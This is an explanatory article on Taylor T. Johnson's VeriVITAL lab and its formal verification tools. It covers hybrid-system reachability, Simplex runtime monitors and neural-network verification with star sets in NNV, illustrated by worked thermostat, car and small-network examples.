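# The VeriVITAL Lab: Taylor T. Johnson's Verification Group from UT Arlington to Vanderbilt

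## What is the VeriVITAL lab, and what does it try to prove?

VeriVITAL, the Verification and Validation for Intelligent and Trustworthy Autonomy Laboratory, is a research group at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. Taylor T. Johnson, an associate professor of computer science, directs the lab, which is housed in Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems (ISIS). The group writes software to prove mathematically that computer-controlled machines stay within safe limits. In recent years many of those machines have contained neural networks.

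According to a CV updated in October 2025, Johnson earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Rice University in 2008, then a master's (2010) and a doctorate (2013) at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Johnson was an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Arlington from September 2013 to August 2016 and has been at Vanderbilt since then. The group's early tools date from the Arlington years.

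Nobody has established when the group took its present name. The earliest datable use is from December 2017, when Johnson founded a Nashville company, Verivital, LLC, to develop and sell verification methods that came out of the group's research. The lab's full name appears on the title slide of Johnson's talk of 12 December 2018, *Safety Assurance in Cyber-Physical Systems built with Learning-Enabled Components*. The lab's page on the code-sharing site GitHub now carries the translation program that Bak, Bogomolov and Johnson (2015) presented in *HyST*, but this doesn't show that the name was in use in 2015, because the group could have moved the code there later.

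### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

Before and during graduate school, Johnson worked several times for the oilfield company Schlumberger on electronics for tools that go down boreholes. In 2010 he worked on a program that estimated how much power a turbine could supply, so that its controller would not stall it. The turbine and its controller form a cyber-physical system, in which software controls a physical process. Cars, power converters and aircraft are other examples.

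In such a system, the software jumps from one mode to another, while quantities such as temperature, speed or voltage change smoothly between jumps. *Verification of Hybrid Systems*, a handbook chapter by Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, notes that such systems are common in safety-critical work in health care, transportation and robotics.

Engineers mostly check these systems by testing, which means running the system or a simulation of it and watching what happens. Each test covers one run. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows. The proof is about the model's equations, so if they describe a stronger heater than the real one, the proof may not hold for the real heater.

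A thermostat is enough to show how this works. The version here comes from Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, in *HyTech*, a paper of 1997 on an early verification program of that name. Write x for the temperature in degrees and x′ for its rate of change in degrees per minute. There are two modes:

- Heater on: x′ = 5 − x. The heater switches off when x reaches 3.
- Heater off: x′ = −x. The heater switches on when x falls to 1.

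The heater starts on, with x at 2. Both modes also require 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, which forces the switch to happen on time. Without this condition, the model would allow a switch at 3 degrees but not require one.

This is a complete hybrid automaton, a model that combines discrete modes with differential equations describing continuous change within each mode. The thermostat is simple enough to solve by hand. Starting from 2 degrees with the heater on, the temperature after t minutes is 5 − 3e^(−t), which reaches 3 after ln(3/2) minutes, or about 24 seconds. The heater then switches off, and the temperature follows 3e^(−t), falling to 1 after ln 3 minutes (about 66 seconds). The heater comes on again, the temperature follows 5 − 4e^(−t), and it returns to 3 after ln 2 minutes (about 42 seconds). The cycle then repeats.

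So the temperature always stays between 1 and 3 degrees, and it passes through every value in that range in both modes. These combinations of mode and temperature make up the thermostat's reachable set, which is all the states the system can reach from its starting states. Verifying a safety requirement means identifying the unsafe states and checking that none is reachable. For example, the thermostat meets the requirement that the room never gets hotter than 4 degrees, because no reachable state is above 3 degrees.

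Here a single well-observed run would have given the same answer, since this thermostat has one starting state and only one possible run from it. Most models allow more than one run. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) uses a thermostat whose heater may come on at any moment after the temperature drops below 19 degrees and must come on by 18. Infinitely many runs are therefore possible from one starting temperature, and testing cannot cover them all.

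### Over-approximation, and the price of it

Few real systems have equations that anyone can solve by hand, and computers can't always find the reachable set either. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) identifies classes of hybrid automata for which an algorithm can always answer a reachability question and classes for which none can. Verification tools therefore often compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more.

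A harder requirement for the thermostat is that the heater must run for less than 40 of the first 60 minutes. To state it, Henzinger and colleagues add a clock, y, and a stopwatch, z, that runs only while the heater is on. A state is unsafe if y is 60 and z is 40 or more. Their program can't work directly with x′ = 5 − x, because the rate depends on the temperature. Between 1 and 3 degrees, 5 − x lies between 2 and 4, so they let the temperature rise at any rate from 2 to 4 degrees per minute while the heater is on, and fall at any rate from 1 to 3 while it is off. The new model includes every run of the true thermostat, along with many that it would never produce.

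HyTech then builds the set of reachable states. It begins with the starting state, adds every state that can follow from letting time pass or switching modes once, and repeats this until it finds no new states. In the second round it finds that the heater first switches off between 15 and 30 seconds; the exact time is 24 seconds. After 73 rounds the set stops growing. It contains no unsafe state, which proves the requirement for the approximate thermostat and therefore for the true one.

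The approximation allows the heater to run for up to 36 minutes in the hour, while the true thermostat runs it for about 23. In the worst case, the heater always warms the room as slowly as the model allows, taking a minute to go from 1 to 3 degrees, and the room always cools as fast as the model allows, taking 40 seconds, so the heater is on three fifths of the time.

If the requirement is tightened so that the heater may run for no more than 30 minutes, the true thermostat still complies easily, but the approximate model contains runs that break the limit, so the program raises a false alarm. In the run that breaks the limit, the room warms at 2 degrees per minute throughout, whereas the real room warms that slowly only as it reaches 3 degrees. An alarm leaves the question open until someone checks whether the run is possible and, if it isn't, refines the model. Henzinger and colleagues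 refine theirs by splitting the heating mode in two at 2 degrees, with tighter rates in each part. That lowers the bound on the heater's running time to 33⅓ minutes, which is still too high. Splitting the cooling mode at the same point lowers it to exactly 30, which meets the requirement.

| Model | Longest heating phase (1 to 3 degrees) | Shortest cooling phase (3 to 1 degrees) | Most heater time in the first hour |
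|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equations | 0.69 min | 1.10 min | 23.3 min |
| One range of rates per mode | 1 min | 0.67 min | 36 min |
| Heating mode cut in two | 0.83 min | 0.67 min | 33⅓ min |
| Both modes cut in two | 0.83 min | 0.83 min | 30 min |

Each cut adds modes, which require more computing. In return, the over-approximation can make a safe system look unsafe, but never the reverse. Much of the lab's later work, including its work on neural networks, aims to get tighter sets with less computing.

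### One proof for any number of aircraft

The thermostat works alone, but at Illinois Johnson and doctoral adviser Sayan Mitra worked on systems in which many machines share a space and react to one another. Johnson's master's thesis, *Fault-Tolerant Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010), was about such groups and their failures. In the summer of 2011, Johnson worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Albuquerque on proofs that satellites avoid collision when they manoeuvre to meet. Johnson's doctoral dissertation was *Uniform verification of safety for parameterized networks of hybrid automata* (2013). "Parameterized" means that the number of machines, N, is left open, and "uniform" means that one proof covers every N.

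The running example was a landing protocol from NASA's Small Aircraft Transportation System (SATS). A proof for five aircraft does not cover six, and the reachable set gets harder to compute with every aircraft, so checking one number after another cannot prove the protocol safe for every number of aircraft. Shinya Umeno's MIT thesis, *Proving safety properties of an aircraft landing protocol*, had proved safety properties by an assertional method, which involves stating properties of the protocol and showing that every step preserves them. Johnson and Mitra wanted to automate this kind of proof.

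Their answer was the small model theorem in *A Small Model Theorem for Rectangular Hybrid Automata Networks* (Johnson and Mitra, 2012). It covers networks of identical agents that meet two conditions. First, each agent is a rectangular hybrid automaton, which means that its variables change at rates between constant bounds, as in the approximate thermostat. Second, each agent has a fixed number of pointers to other agents, through which it can read their state. In a landing queue, each aircraft would naturally point to the one ahead.

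Suppose the requirement is that no two aircraft on the approach ever come closer than a set distance. The proof goes by induction over steps. It shows that the aircraft are far enough apart at the start, and that if they are far enough apart before a step, they still are after it. A step is either one aircraft changing mode (from holding to approach, say) or time passing while all of them fly on.

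If the second part fails with 50 aircraft, there is a moment when every pair has its proper distance, followed by a step that leaves two aircraft, A and B, too close. Only a few of the 50 are involved: A and B, the aircraft that changed mode if it was a third one, and the aircraft their pointers lead to. If all the others are removed, the remaining aircraft still have their proper distances before the step, since removing aircraft can't push two others together. The step is still possible, because fewer aircraft means fewer conditions to satisfy while time passes, and it still leaves A and B too close. Any failure among 50 aircraft would therefore also occur among a few.

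The reduction follows from this. If a computer checks every network up to the size of that handful and finds no step that spoils the spacing, then no such step exists for 50 aircraft or for 5,000. The size of the handful depends on the form of the requirement and the number of pointers, not on the total number of aircraft.

The paper won the best paper award across three conferences that met together in Stockholm in June 2012. It also introduced Passel, a prototype program that uses Z3 for the finite check. Z3 is a solver from Microsoft Research that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once.

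As with the thermostat's false alarm, a requirement can be true and still fail the induction. If two aircraft are exactly the minimum distance apart with the faster one behind, the spacing meets the requirement but violates it a second later. The protocol may never let aircraft get into that position, but the requirement alone doesn't rule it out. To complete the induction, someone has to find a stronger statement that does.

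Passel looks for one automatically. According to the University of Illinois project page, *Passel Tool*, it first uses an existing program, PHAVer, to compute the reachable set of a small network, such as one with three agents. It keeps only what that set implies about one agent or a pair, and guesses that the same holds for every agent or every pair. Passel then checks by induction whether the guess holds for any number of agents, so a bad guess only wastes time.

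On a simple model of the SATS protocol, the search took 4.5 seconds and the induction took 14.7 seconds. On a more detailed model, they took about 14 and 81 seconds. Passel also proved the safety of Fischer's algorithm, which uses timing to stop two processes from using a shared resource at once, in about two and a half minutes. When Johnson and Mitra gave it a faulty version of the algorithm, the safety property failed, as it should, but the check took nearly two hours. These results are encouraging for small models, but the SATS models include only the core of the landing protocol, and a system whose rates depend on its state, like the exact thermostat, must be approximated before Passel can check it.

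Johnson and Mitra had also tried to verify the protocol in a separate case study, *Parametrized Verification of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, presented in Beijing in April 2012. There they searched in the opposite direction, working backward from the unsafe states. They used a program called MCMT to collect every state that could lead to an unsafe one, then checked that no starting state was among them.

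Two years later Johnson and Mitra (2014) returned to computing reachable sets for a fixed number of agents, and used the fact that the agents are identical. If it doesn't matter which aircraft is in which position, a program can drop their names and store far fewer combinations. In some instances their prototype handled networks of hundreds of automata. By then Johnson was at Arlington. The last release of Passel dates from April 2014. According to its page, the program was to continue as a module of HyST, the translation tool the new group was helping to build.

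## What did the group build at Arlington, and what moved to Vanderbilt?

Passel completes its analysis before the machine is switched on. While at Arlington, Johnson also helped to write rtreach (for "real-time reachability"), a program that computes reachable sets while the machine is running, fast enough to affect what the machine does next. It came out of work with Marco Caccamo, Lui Sha, and Stanley Bak of the Air Force Research Laboratory.

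### When should the safe controller take over?

Engineers often have a controller that performs well but is too complicated to prove safe. The Simplex architecture lets them use it anyway by adding a simpler controller that they have proved safe, and a monitor that switches to the proven one before the system becomes unsafe.

A monitor can easily keep the system safe by switching to the safety controller early, as Bak, Johnson and colleagues noted in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2014). But every needless switch gives up the better performance of the complicated controller. Ideally, the monitor would predict the state that the current command leads to, and switch only if the safety controller could not recover from that state.

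One way to find the recoverable states is to simulate the safety controller from a grid of starting points, but this becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 11 variables and 100 values for each, there are 10²² starting points, which would take 317 million years to simulate at a microsecond each. A day of computing allows about ten values per variable. For an angle, that means one sample every 36 degrees, and the real state may lie between two samples.

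Another way, for systems with linear equations, is to calculate an ellipsoid of states inside which the safety controller can keep the system indefinitely. Checking whether a state x is inside takes one formula, xᵀPx < 1, where P is a matrix the engineers calculate in advance. However, an ellipsoid leaves out many recoverable states. Some of the loss is due to its shape, since a ball fills 31% of the box around it in four dimensions and only 0.25% in ten. The method also excludes states where the safety controller would have to push the motor to its limit, and it needs a buffer at the edge to allow for any command the complicated controller might give.

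Bak and colleagues combined the ellipsoid with reachability. Their monitor lets the system leave the ellipsoid as long as the safety controller is guaranteed to bring it back without breaking any limit on the way. The older proof already covers states inside the ellipsoid, so the program only has to compute the reachable set for the short time until the system returns.

### Growing a box until the deadline

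Existing reachability programs were not meant to run inside a controller, so the group wrote its own, using a method called face-lifting. It works like this:

1. The program draws a box around the current state, which means a range of values for each variable.
2. For each face of the box, it finds a bound on how fast the face can move. The engineer supplies a function that gives the highest and lowest rates of change anywhere in a given box.
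3. It works out how far each face could travel in one time step and marks off a strip of that width along the face. Rates inside the strip may be higher than at the face itself, so it checks them again. If the estimated width has doubled, or a face that seemed to be moving inward turns out to move outward, it builds the strip again.
4. It moves time forward to the first moment when a face could leave its strip. The box at that moment becomes the new starting box, and the program repeats the process until it has covered the whole period.
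5. If there is time left before the deadline, it halves the step and starts again from the current state. Smaller steps give a tighter box.

If the boxes touch an unsafe state, or the last box is not inside the ellipsoid, the pass has not shown that continuing is safe. If no pass succeeds by the deadline, the monitor switches to the safety controller. A single successful pass is enough, even a coarse one, because the boxes over-approximate the reachable set. Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues state this property as a lemma in *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a later paper from the group.

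For example, a car might be travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second, with a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds. The unproven controller can accelerate at 2 m/s² at most, and the safety controller brakes at 4 m/s². If the unproven controller stays in control until the next check, the car may travel up to 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 10.2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 13.0 metres, so the car needs about 14.0 metres in all.

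At 20 metres from the wall it may carry on, because the safety controller can still stop it at the next check. At 14 metres it must brake at once, and it stops after 12.5 metres, 1.5 metres short of the wall.

The program doesn't know these formulas. In a simplified version of the box method, it assumes that the car covers each time step at the highest speed possible during that step, so it overestimates the distance. Suppose the car is 14.4 metres from the wall:

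| Time step | Distance the car seems to need | Decision at 14.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 14.54 m | Brake |
| 0.05 s | 14.28 m | Carry on |
| 0.025 s | 14.15 m | Carry on |
| Exact answer | 14.02 m | Carry on |

The first pass raises a false alarm, like the approximate thermostat, and the second clears it. If the processor had time for only one pass, the car would brake unnecessarily but would not hit the wall.

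### The pendulum test and the timing problem

Bak and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a moving cart has to keep upright. The system has four variables (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole) and a limit on how hard the motor can push. Earlier researchers had used the same pendulum for the ellipsoid design, so Bak and colleagues could compare the two methods directly.

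The conference paper *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2015) reports that the region in which the complicated controller could stay in charge was 227% larger than with the ellipsoid alone. The best possible gain, estimated from simulations, was 247%, so the method captured more than nine tenths of the region that seemed recoverable. This is a strong result, but it covers only one small system.

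Boxes overestimate the reachable set more and more over long periods. The true set is often tilted or curved, so each new box adds corners that the system can't reach, and the next step is computed from a box that includes them. The method trades tight control of this error for speed, since the work per step typically grows only in proportion to the number of variables. It suits a pendulum that returns to its ellipsoid quickly, but would be much less suitable if recovery were slow.

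The program also has to fit on the small processors that control real machines. The longer journal version, published in February 2016 under the same title, describes running it on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers. Sergiy Bogomolov, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) that the code is a standalone C package without recursion or data structures that grow during a run. Recursion and growing data structures can make a program's running time and memory use hard to predict.

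Johnson describes rtreach as having guarantees on worst-case execution time. Each step covers at least half the requested time, so the number of steps in a pass is limited, and the program can stop at its deadline with whatever answer it has. But nobody knows beforehand how precise that answer will be. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, objected that many safety-critical systems need an upper bound on the running time of every task. They changed an existing algorithm so that its precision can be adjusted to the time left. The smallest worst-case bound they obtained, on an Infineon microprocessor, was 32.861 milliseconds. That is just under a third of the car's tenth of a second, though a model of a car might take longer than the system they tested.

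### HyST, Hynger and SLforge

Engineers use the other Arlington tools before a machine runs, while they are still working with models of it. Each verification program has its own input language, so engineers used to have to rewrite a model by hand to try it in a second program. HyST automates this. It reads a hybrid automaton in the format of SpaceEx, a widely used verifier, or in an interchange format called CIF, and translates it for the programs Flow\*, dReach, HyComp and HyCreate. It can also produce a model for Simulink, MathWorks' commercial program for designing control systems.

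The group added HyRG, a generator of random hybrid automata, to HyST. It produces models in the formats of several verifiers, so they can be used to test those verifiers. HyST also contributed to a 2016 paper by Bak, Bogomolov, Thomas Henzinger, Johnson and Pradyot Prakash on replacing difficult equations with simpler ones that hold in separate regions. Cutting the thermostat's modes at 2 degrees was a small case of the same idea. The paper won the award for best software repeatability at the main conference on hybrid systems, in Vienna in April 2016. The award recognizes results that others can reproduce by running the software, rather than improvements in a method's speed or tightness.

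Hynger addresses a different problem, which arises when engineers upgrade one part of a machine but other parts still rely on the old design. *CRII*, the abstract of Johnson's National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, gives the example of a 2011 recall of more than 1.5 million vehicles in the United States. The manufacturer had upgraded a physical part of the transmission without suitably changing the software. Johnson calls this a cyber-physical specification mismatch.

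When an upgrade breaks an assumption, often nobody has written that assumption down. Hynger helps to recover it from the system's behavior. It adds recording code to a Simulink model, runs the model, and passes the recordings to Daikon, a program that looks for conditions that held throughout. For a power converter, Daikon might find that the output never rose above 5.1 volts. If the new part lets the output reach 5.3 volts and the software still relies on the old limit, there is a mismatch.

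Like Passel's guesses, these conditions may be wrong, because a later run could violate them. Omar Beg, Johnson and Ali Davoudi extended the approach beyond upgrades in a 2017 paper on detecting false data that an attacker feeds into a small direct-current power network.

All of this assumes that Simulink works properly. Engineers draw a control system as a diagram of connected blocks, and Simulink simulates it and turns it into code for the machine. A bug in Simulink could produce code that behaves differently from the model, and a proof about the model would then not apply to the machine. *New UTA research will automatically check for bugs in cyber-physical systems*, an announcement from the University of Texas at Arlington, describes a project to find such bugs automatically. Johnson ran it with Christoph Csallner, another computer scientist there.

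Their first program, CyFuzz (2016), generates random Simulink models and uses differential testing, which means processing the same model in more than one way and comparing the results. If they differ when they should agree, something is wrong. This method doesn't require knowing the correct output in advance, which would be hard for a randomly generated model.

In 2018, Shafiul Chowdhury, Johnson, Csallner and colleagues reported in *Automatically Finding Bugs in a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain With SLforge* that SLforge, the successor to CyFuzz, had found bugs in Simulink. That September, MathWorks, which makes Simulink, gave Csallner and Johnson $32,000 for further work. This led to SLEMI (2020), a program that uses a different kind of test. It changes a model in ways that should make no difference for a given input, then checks that they make none.

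### Who paid for it

Most of these tools go back to two summers at the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate in Rome, New York, where Johnson worked with Bak and Steven Drager in 2014 and 2015. Johnson credits the visits with HyST, Hynger and the papers on real-time reachability. The fellowships were small, at $27,980 and $43,575, but their subjects were already inferring specifications from tests and protecting systems while they run. Larger grants on related subjects followed between April and September 2015:

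| Funder | Subject | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Unplanned group behaviour in distributed systems | $499,546 | April 2015 to April 2017 |
| NSF, research initiation award (CRII) | Safe upgrades | $174,634 | June 2015 to June 2017 |
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) | Specification mismatches and safe upgrades | $397,806 | August 2015 to August 2018 |
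| NSF, with Csallner | Bugs in development software | $498,437 | September 2015 to August 2019 |

Together they came to about $1.57 million for a group that was not yet two years old. The plan for the CRII award combined the tools. Johnson proposed to infer specifications from models and from runs, and to look for mismatches between them. Since a complex design may have too many mismatches to find in advance, a monitor would check for the rest during operation and fall back on a Simplex architecture when it found one. He planned to test this on a small electricity grid connected to solar panels.

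### The move in August 2016

In February 2016 Johnson won a Young Investigator award from AFOSR, worth $357,564 over three years from 1 August. On 14 March Johnson gave an invited talk on automated formal verification at Vanderbilt's department of electrical engineering and computer science. Johnson also spoke on this theme at the University of Michigan six days earlier and in Maryland two weeks later. The Vanderbilt appointment began in August.

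Both NSF grants that Johnson led also moved to Vanderbilt. Johnson's CV lists two award numbers for each. The CRII award was 1464311 at Arlington and also appears as 1713253, and the grant with Csallner appears as 1527398 and 1736323. The later numbers begin with 17, for fiscal year 2017, which is consistent with NSF reissuing the grants to Vanderbilt after the move. The CV lists only one number for the AFOSR grant on mismatches, so it doesn't show which university managed that grant's last two years.

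The Young Investigator award was harder to transfer. Because of "contractual issues", according to his CV, Johnson had to apply again and compete against new candidates. He won the award again in October 2017, and the new grant started in February 2018, a year and a half after the first was due to begin. Its title was nearly the same, with "understandable" added to "reusable" formal verification. The CV lists the new grant at $437,469, while Vanderbilt University's *CPS verification expert wins Air Force young investigator research award* gives $450,000 and reports that AFOSR awarded a total of $19.1 million to 43 people that year. Johnson lists both of his awards at their full value, so it is unclear whether the Air Force paid out any of the first.

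Much of the Arlington work continued across the two universities. Johnson and Csallner kept looking for bugs in Simulink, and in 2019 they won another $248,473 from NSF to do so with deep learning. Johnson also worked with Davoudi, who stayed at Arlington, on a $640,000 Navy project to verify networks of power converters from 2018 to 2021. The study of mismatches continued in a 2018 journal paper. Its first author, Luan Viet Nguyen, had remained a student at Arlington. Nguyen (2021), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates the work with Johnson at Arlington from January 2014 to May 2018.

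The group worked on real-time reachability the longest. In the 2019 paper, Tran and colleagues extended it to groups of machines, each of which checks its own safety as it computes its own reachable set. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies it to autonomous vehicles, in a harder version of the car and wall example. The car switches to its safety controller if its reachable set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. Other researchers are still working on when to switch. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), which deals with Simplex designs that have several candidate controllers, cites the lab's 2022 work.

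By then some of the unproven controllers were neural networks. The monitor could treat them like any other controller, because it only computes where a command could take the machine and whether the safety controller could still recover. It doesn't examine how the unproven controller produced the command.

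## How did the lab turn to neural networks?

Xiang, Tran and Johnson began to analyse neural networks themselves in August 2017, a year after the move, in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*. They wanted to know which outputs a network can produce when its inputs vary within a known range. The journal version followed in March 2018.

The networks they studied consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. A common activation function is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

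### Simulation with a safety margin

Like any testing, sample runs of a network leave gaps. Xiang and colleagues closed them like this:

1. Cut the input range into small boxes.
2. Run the network once, at the centre of each box.
3. Bound how far the output could move if the input moved anywhere within its box. They call this bound the maximum sensitivity. For each neuron, the program finds the highest and lowest possible weighted sums and applies the activation function to both. This works for any activation function that never falls as its input rises. The largest deviation in one layer sets the box size for the next.
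4. Draw a box of the final size around each simulated output. Together these boxes contain the whole reachable set.

They tried it on a network with five hidden neurons that predicts the position of a robotic arm from the angles of its two joints. The training data covered angles from 75 to 105 degrees, but the joints could range from 60 to 120, and the predicted position had to stay within a safe rectangle over that whole range. With boxes of radius 0.05 radians, the result was inconclusive. They also ran 5,000 random tests and found no unsafe output, but such tests could not prove that none existed. Reducing the radius to 0.02 let them prove that the predicted position always stayed within the rectangle.

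That radius requires about 27 boxes per joint, or 729 in all. A network with five inputs, divided just as finely, would need about 14 million boxes, so the method suits networks with few inputs.

The question came from the group's earlier work. In 2017, the same three people had published two papers on estimating reachable sets for switched linear systems, which jump between modes that each follow linear equations. Those papers relied on Lyapunov functions, the kind of function behind the ellipsoid in the Simplex design. A Lyapunov function tracks how a state evolves over time, but a network that only turns inputs into outputs has no evolving state, so the group used maximum sensitivity instead.

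### The timing of the DARPA award

The lab turned to neural networks before DARPA, the US military's research agency, made an award to Vanderbilt under its Assured Autonomy programme in April 2018. The first paper on them was eight months old by then. The group had posted a second, on ReLU networks, in December 2017, and two more in February 2018: *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models of Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* and *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. In the first paper, the group credited the NSF grants that Johnson brought from Arlington, along with Air Force money, and didn't mention DARPA.

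The award may still have mattered. Researchers write proposals months before an award, so the prospect of funding could have encouraged the early papers. The software also came later. The online repository for the lab's main tool dates from 20 August 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code. The 2019 paper on star sets credits DARPA as well as the Air Force. The grant most likely helped pay for a large expansion of work the lab had already chosen to do.

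### Star sets

The group's early exact method for ReLU networks used polytopes, flat-sided shapes such as polygons and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Passing a polytope through a layer's weights takes a lot of computing. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues switched to star sets, which Bak and Parasara Sridhar Duggirala had already used for large linear systems.

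A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the weights α₁ to αₘ. It contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d.

For example, with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both weights between −1 and 1, the star set is a square.

The first half of a layer, which multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b, is easy. The new centre is Wc + b, each new basis vector is Wvᵢ, and the constraints stay the same.

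ReLU is harder. If a neuron's input is never negative, the star stays the same. If it is never positive, the program sets that coordinate to zero. If it can be either, the exact method splits the star in two. One piece gets the extra constraint that the input is at least zero, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. In the other piece, the input is negative, so the coordinate becomes zero. Each neuron can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons may need up to 2^N.

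The approximate method keeps a single star. If the neuron's input x ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the program lets the output y take any value in a triangle around the true function:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Each such neuron adds one weight and three constraints to the star, and the number of stars stays at one.

### A network small enough to check by hand

An example network has one input x between −2 and 2 and three hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and h₃ = ReLU(x + 2). Its output, h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + 2, must never exceed 0.5.

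The input star has centre 0, basis vector 1, and a weight α between −2 and 2. Before ReLU, the hidden layer turns it into a star with centre (0, 0, 2) and basis vector (1, −1, 1), with the same limits on α. The third coordinate, α + 2, is never negative, so it needs no cut. The first can have either sign, so the exact method cuts the star at α = 0:

- For α ≥ 0, the hidden values are (α, 0, α + 2), and the output is α − 0 − (α + 2) + 2 = 0.
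- For α < 0, they are (0, −α, α + 2), and the output is 0 + α − (α + 2) + 2 = 0.

The output is therefore always 0, which meets the requirement. Two stars are enough, although three neurons could in principle produce eight.

The triangles allow h₁ to be as high as (x + 2)/2 and h₂ as high as (2 − x)/2. At x = 0, both are actually 0, but the triangles allow each to be anything from 0 to 1. Taking h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 gives an output of 1, and swapping the two values gives −1. No other x gives a wider range, so the approximate method gives an output range of −1 to 1 and cannot prove the requirement.

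Cruder approximations do worse. DeepPoly, a method from ETH Zurich, uses only two of the triangle's three sides. Plain intervals track each neuron's range separately and lose the fact that all three depend on the same x.

| Method | Outputs it allows | Proves "at most 0.5"? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | 0 | Yes |
| Star set with triangles | −1 to 1 | No |
| Two sides of the triangle | −2 to 2 | No |
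| Plain intervals | −4 to 4 | No |

As with the thermostat, a split in the right place removes the false alarm. If the program analyses x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately, no neuron changes sign within either half, and the approximate method also gives exactly 0.

### Tests on aircraft collision avoidance

The standard test for such methods is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers trained 45 networks to replace a lookup table that took up too much memory. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Property 3, for example, requires that in certain encounters "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score.

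Tran and colleagues tested 17 combinations of network and property in 2019. The exact star method proved all 17 safe, on average 19 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact solver. But the star method ran on 90 processor cores, while Reluplex used only one. On one of these problems, the star method took 790 seconds with a single core, and Reluplex took 653. The star method was faster largely because different cores can process different stars.

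The approximate star method did better on equal terms. On a single core, it ran 118 times faster than Reluplex on average and proved 14 of the 17. The group's own version of DeepPoly proved 6. Zonotopes, which replace the triangle with a parallelogram, proved 5, though in a fraction of a second each.

When a network is unsafe, the exact method can also return every input that causes the failure. In one test with a deliberately violated property, 60 of the 421 output stars reached the unsafe region, and tracing them back to the inputs took about a second. Xiaodong Yang, Johnson and colleagues later used unsafe reachable sets to retrain faulty networks until they were provably safe, according to Vanderbilt University's list of project papers.

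### NNV, from collision avoidance to images

The lab built these methods into NNV, the Neural Network Verification tool, and wrote it in MATLAB because many control engineers already use that language. NNV reads descriptions of the controlled machine through HyST, the translator from the Arlington years. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran the tool on all 45 ACAS Xu networks for two properties, using four cores. On property 3, the exact method found 42 networks safe and 3 unsafe in 1,371 seconds, while Reluplex took 28,454. ReluVal, another tool, got the same answers in 416 seconds, and on property 4 it took 27 seconds while NNV took 470. The approximate star method proved safety for 29 of the 42 safe networks on property 3 and 32 of 42 on property 4, taking under a minute for each property.

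The group also tested a neural network controlling a machine, the kind of system the lab first studied. A cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons had to keep a safe gap for five seconds after the car ahead braked. For a simplified linear model of the cars, NNV proved some cases safe but found the controller unsafe when the lead car started below 27 metres per second. The network had been trained on the model without friction, and when the group added a tiny friction term, all the cases were unsafe.

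*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) uses a different form of star for images, in which the centre and basis vectors are themselves images. The set might contain every version of a photograph in which certain pixels are slightly brighter. If the network gives the same label to all of them, it is robust to that change. Tran and colleagues reported using ImageStars on VGG16 and VGG19, image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters.

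In 2021 the group turned to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, and measured the percentage of pixels whose labels it could prove robust. Finding the exact range of each neuron requires solving linear optimization problems, so the group let users choose what share to solve and accept looser bounds for the rest. This "relaxed" method became part of NNV 2.0, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues presented in 2023. NNV 2.0 also added recurrent networks, which process sequences, and neural ordinary differential equations, which treat a network as a continuous process, according to VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*.

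### What the newest version adds

The latest release, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), combines several prototypes that the lab had built separately. Most of them are new forms of star set. In the form for video, the centre is a whole clip and each basis vector describes a way the clip could change. On ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits, NNV3 proved seven robust and could not decide the other three. Another form lets the network's weights vary, as they do when engineers round them to save memory. With the weights of one layer off by up to 0.2% of their range, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images kept their labels, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

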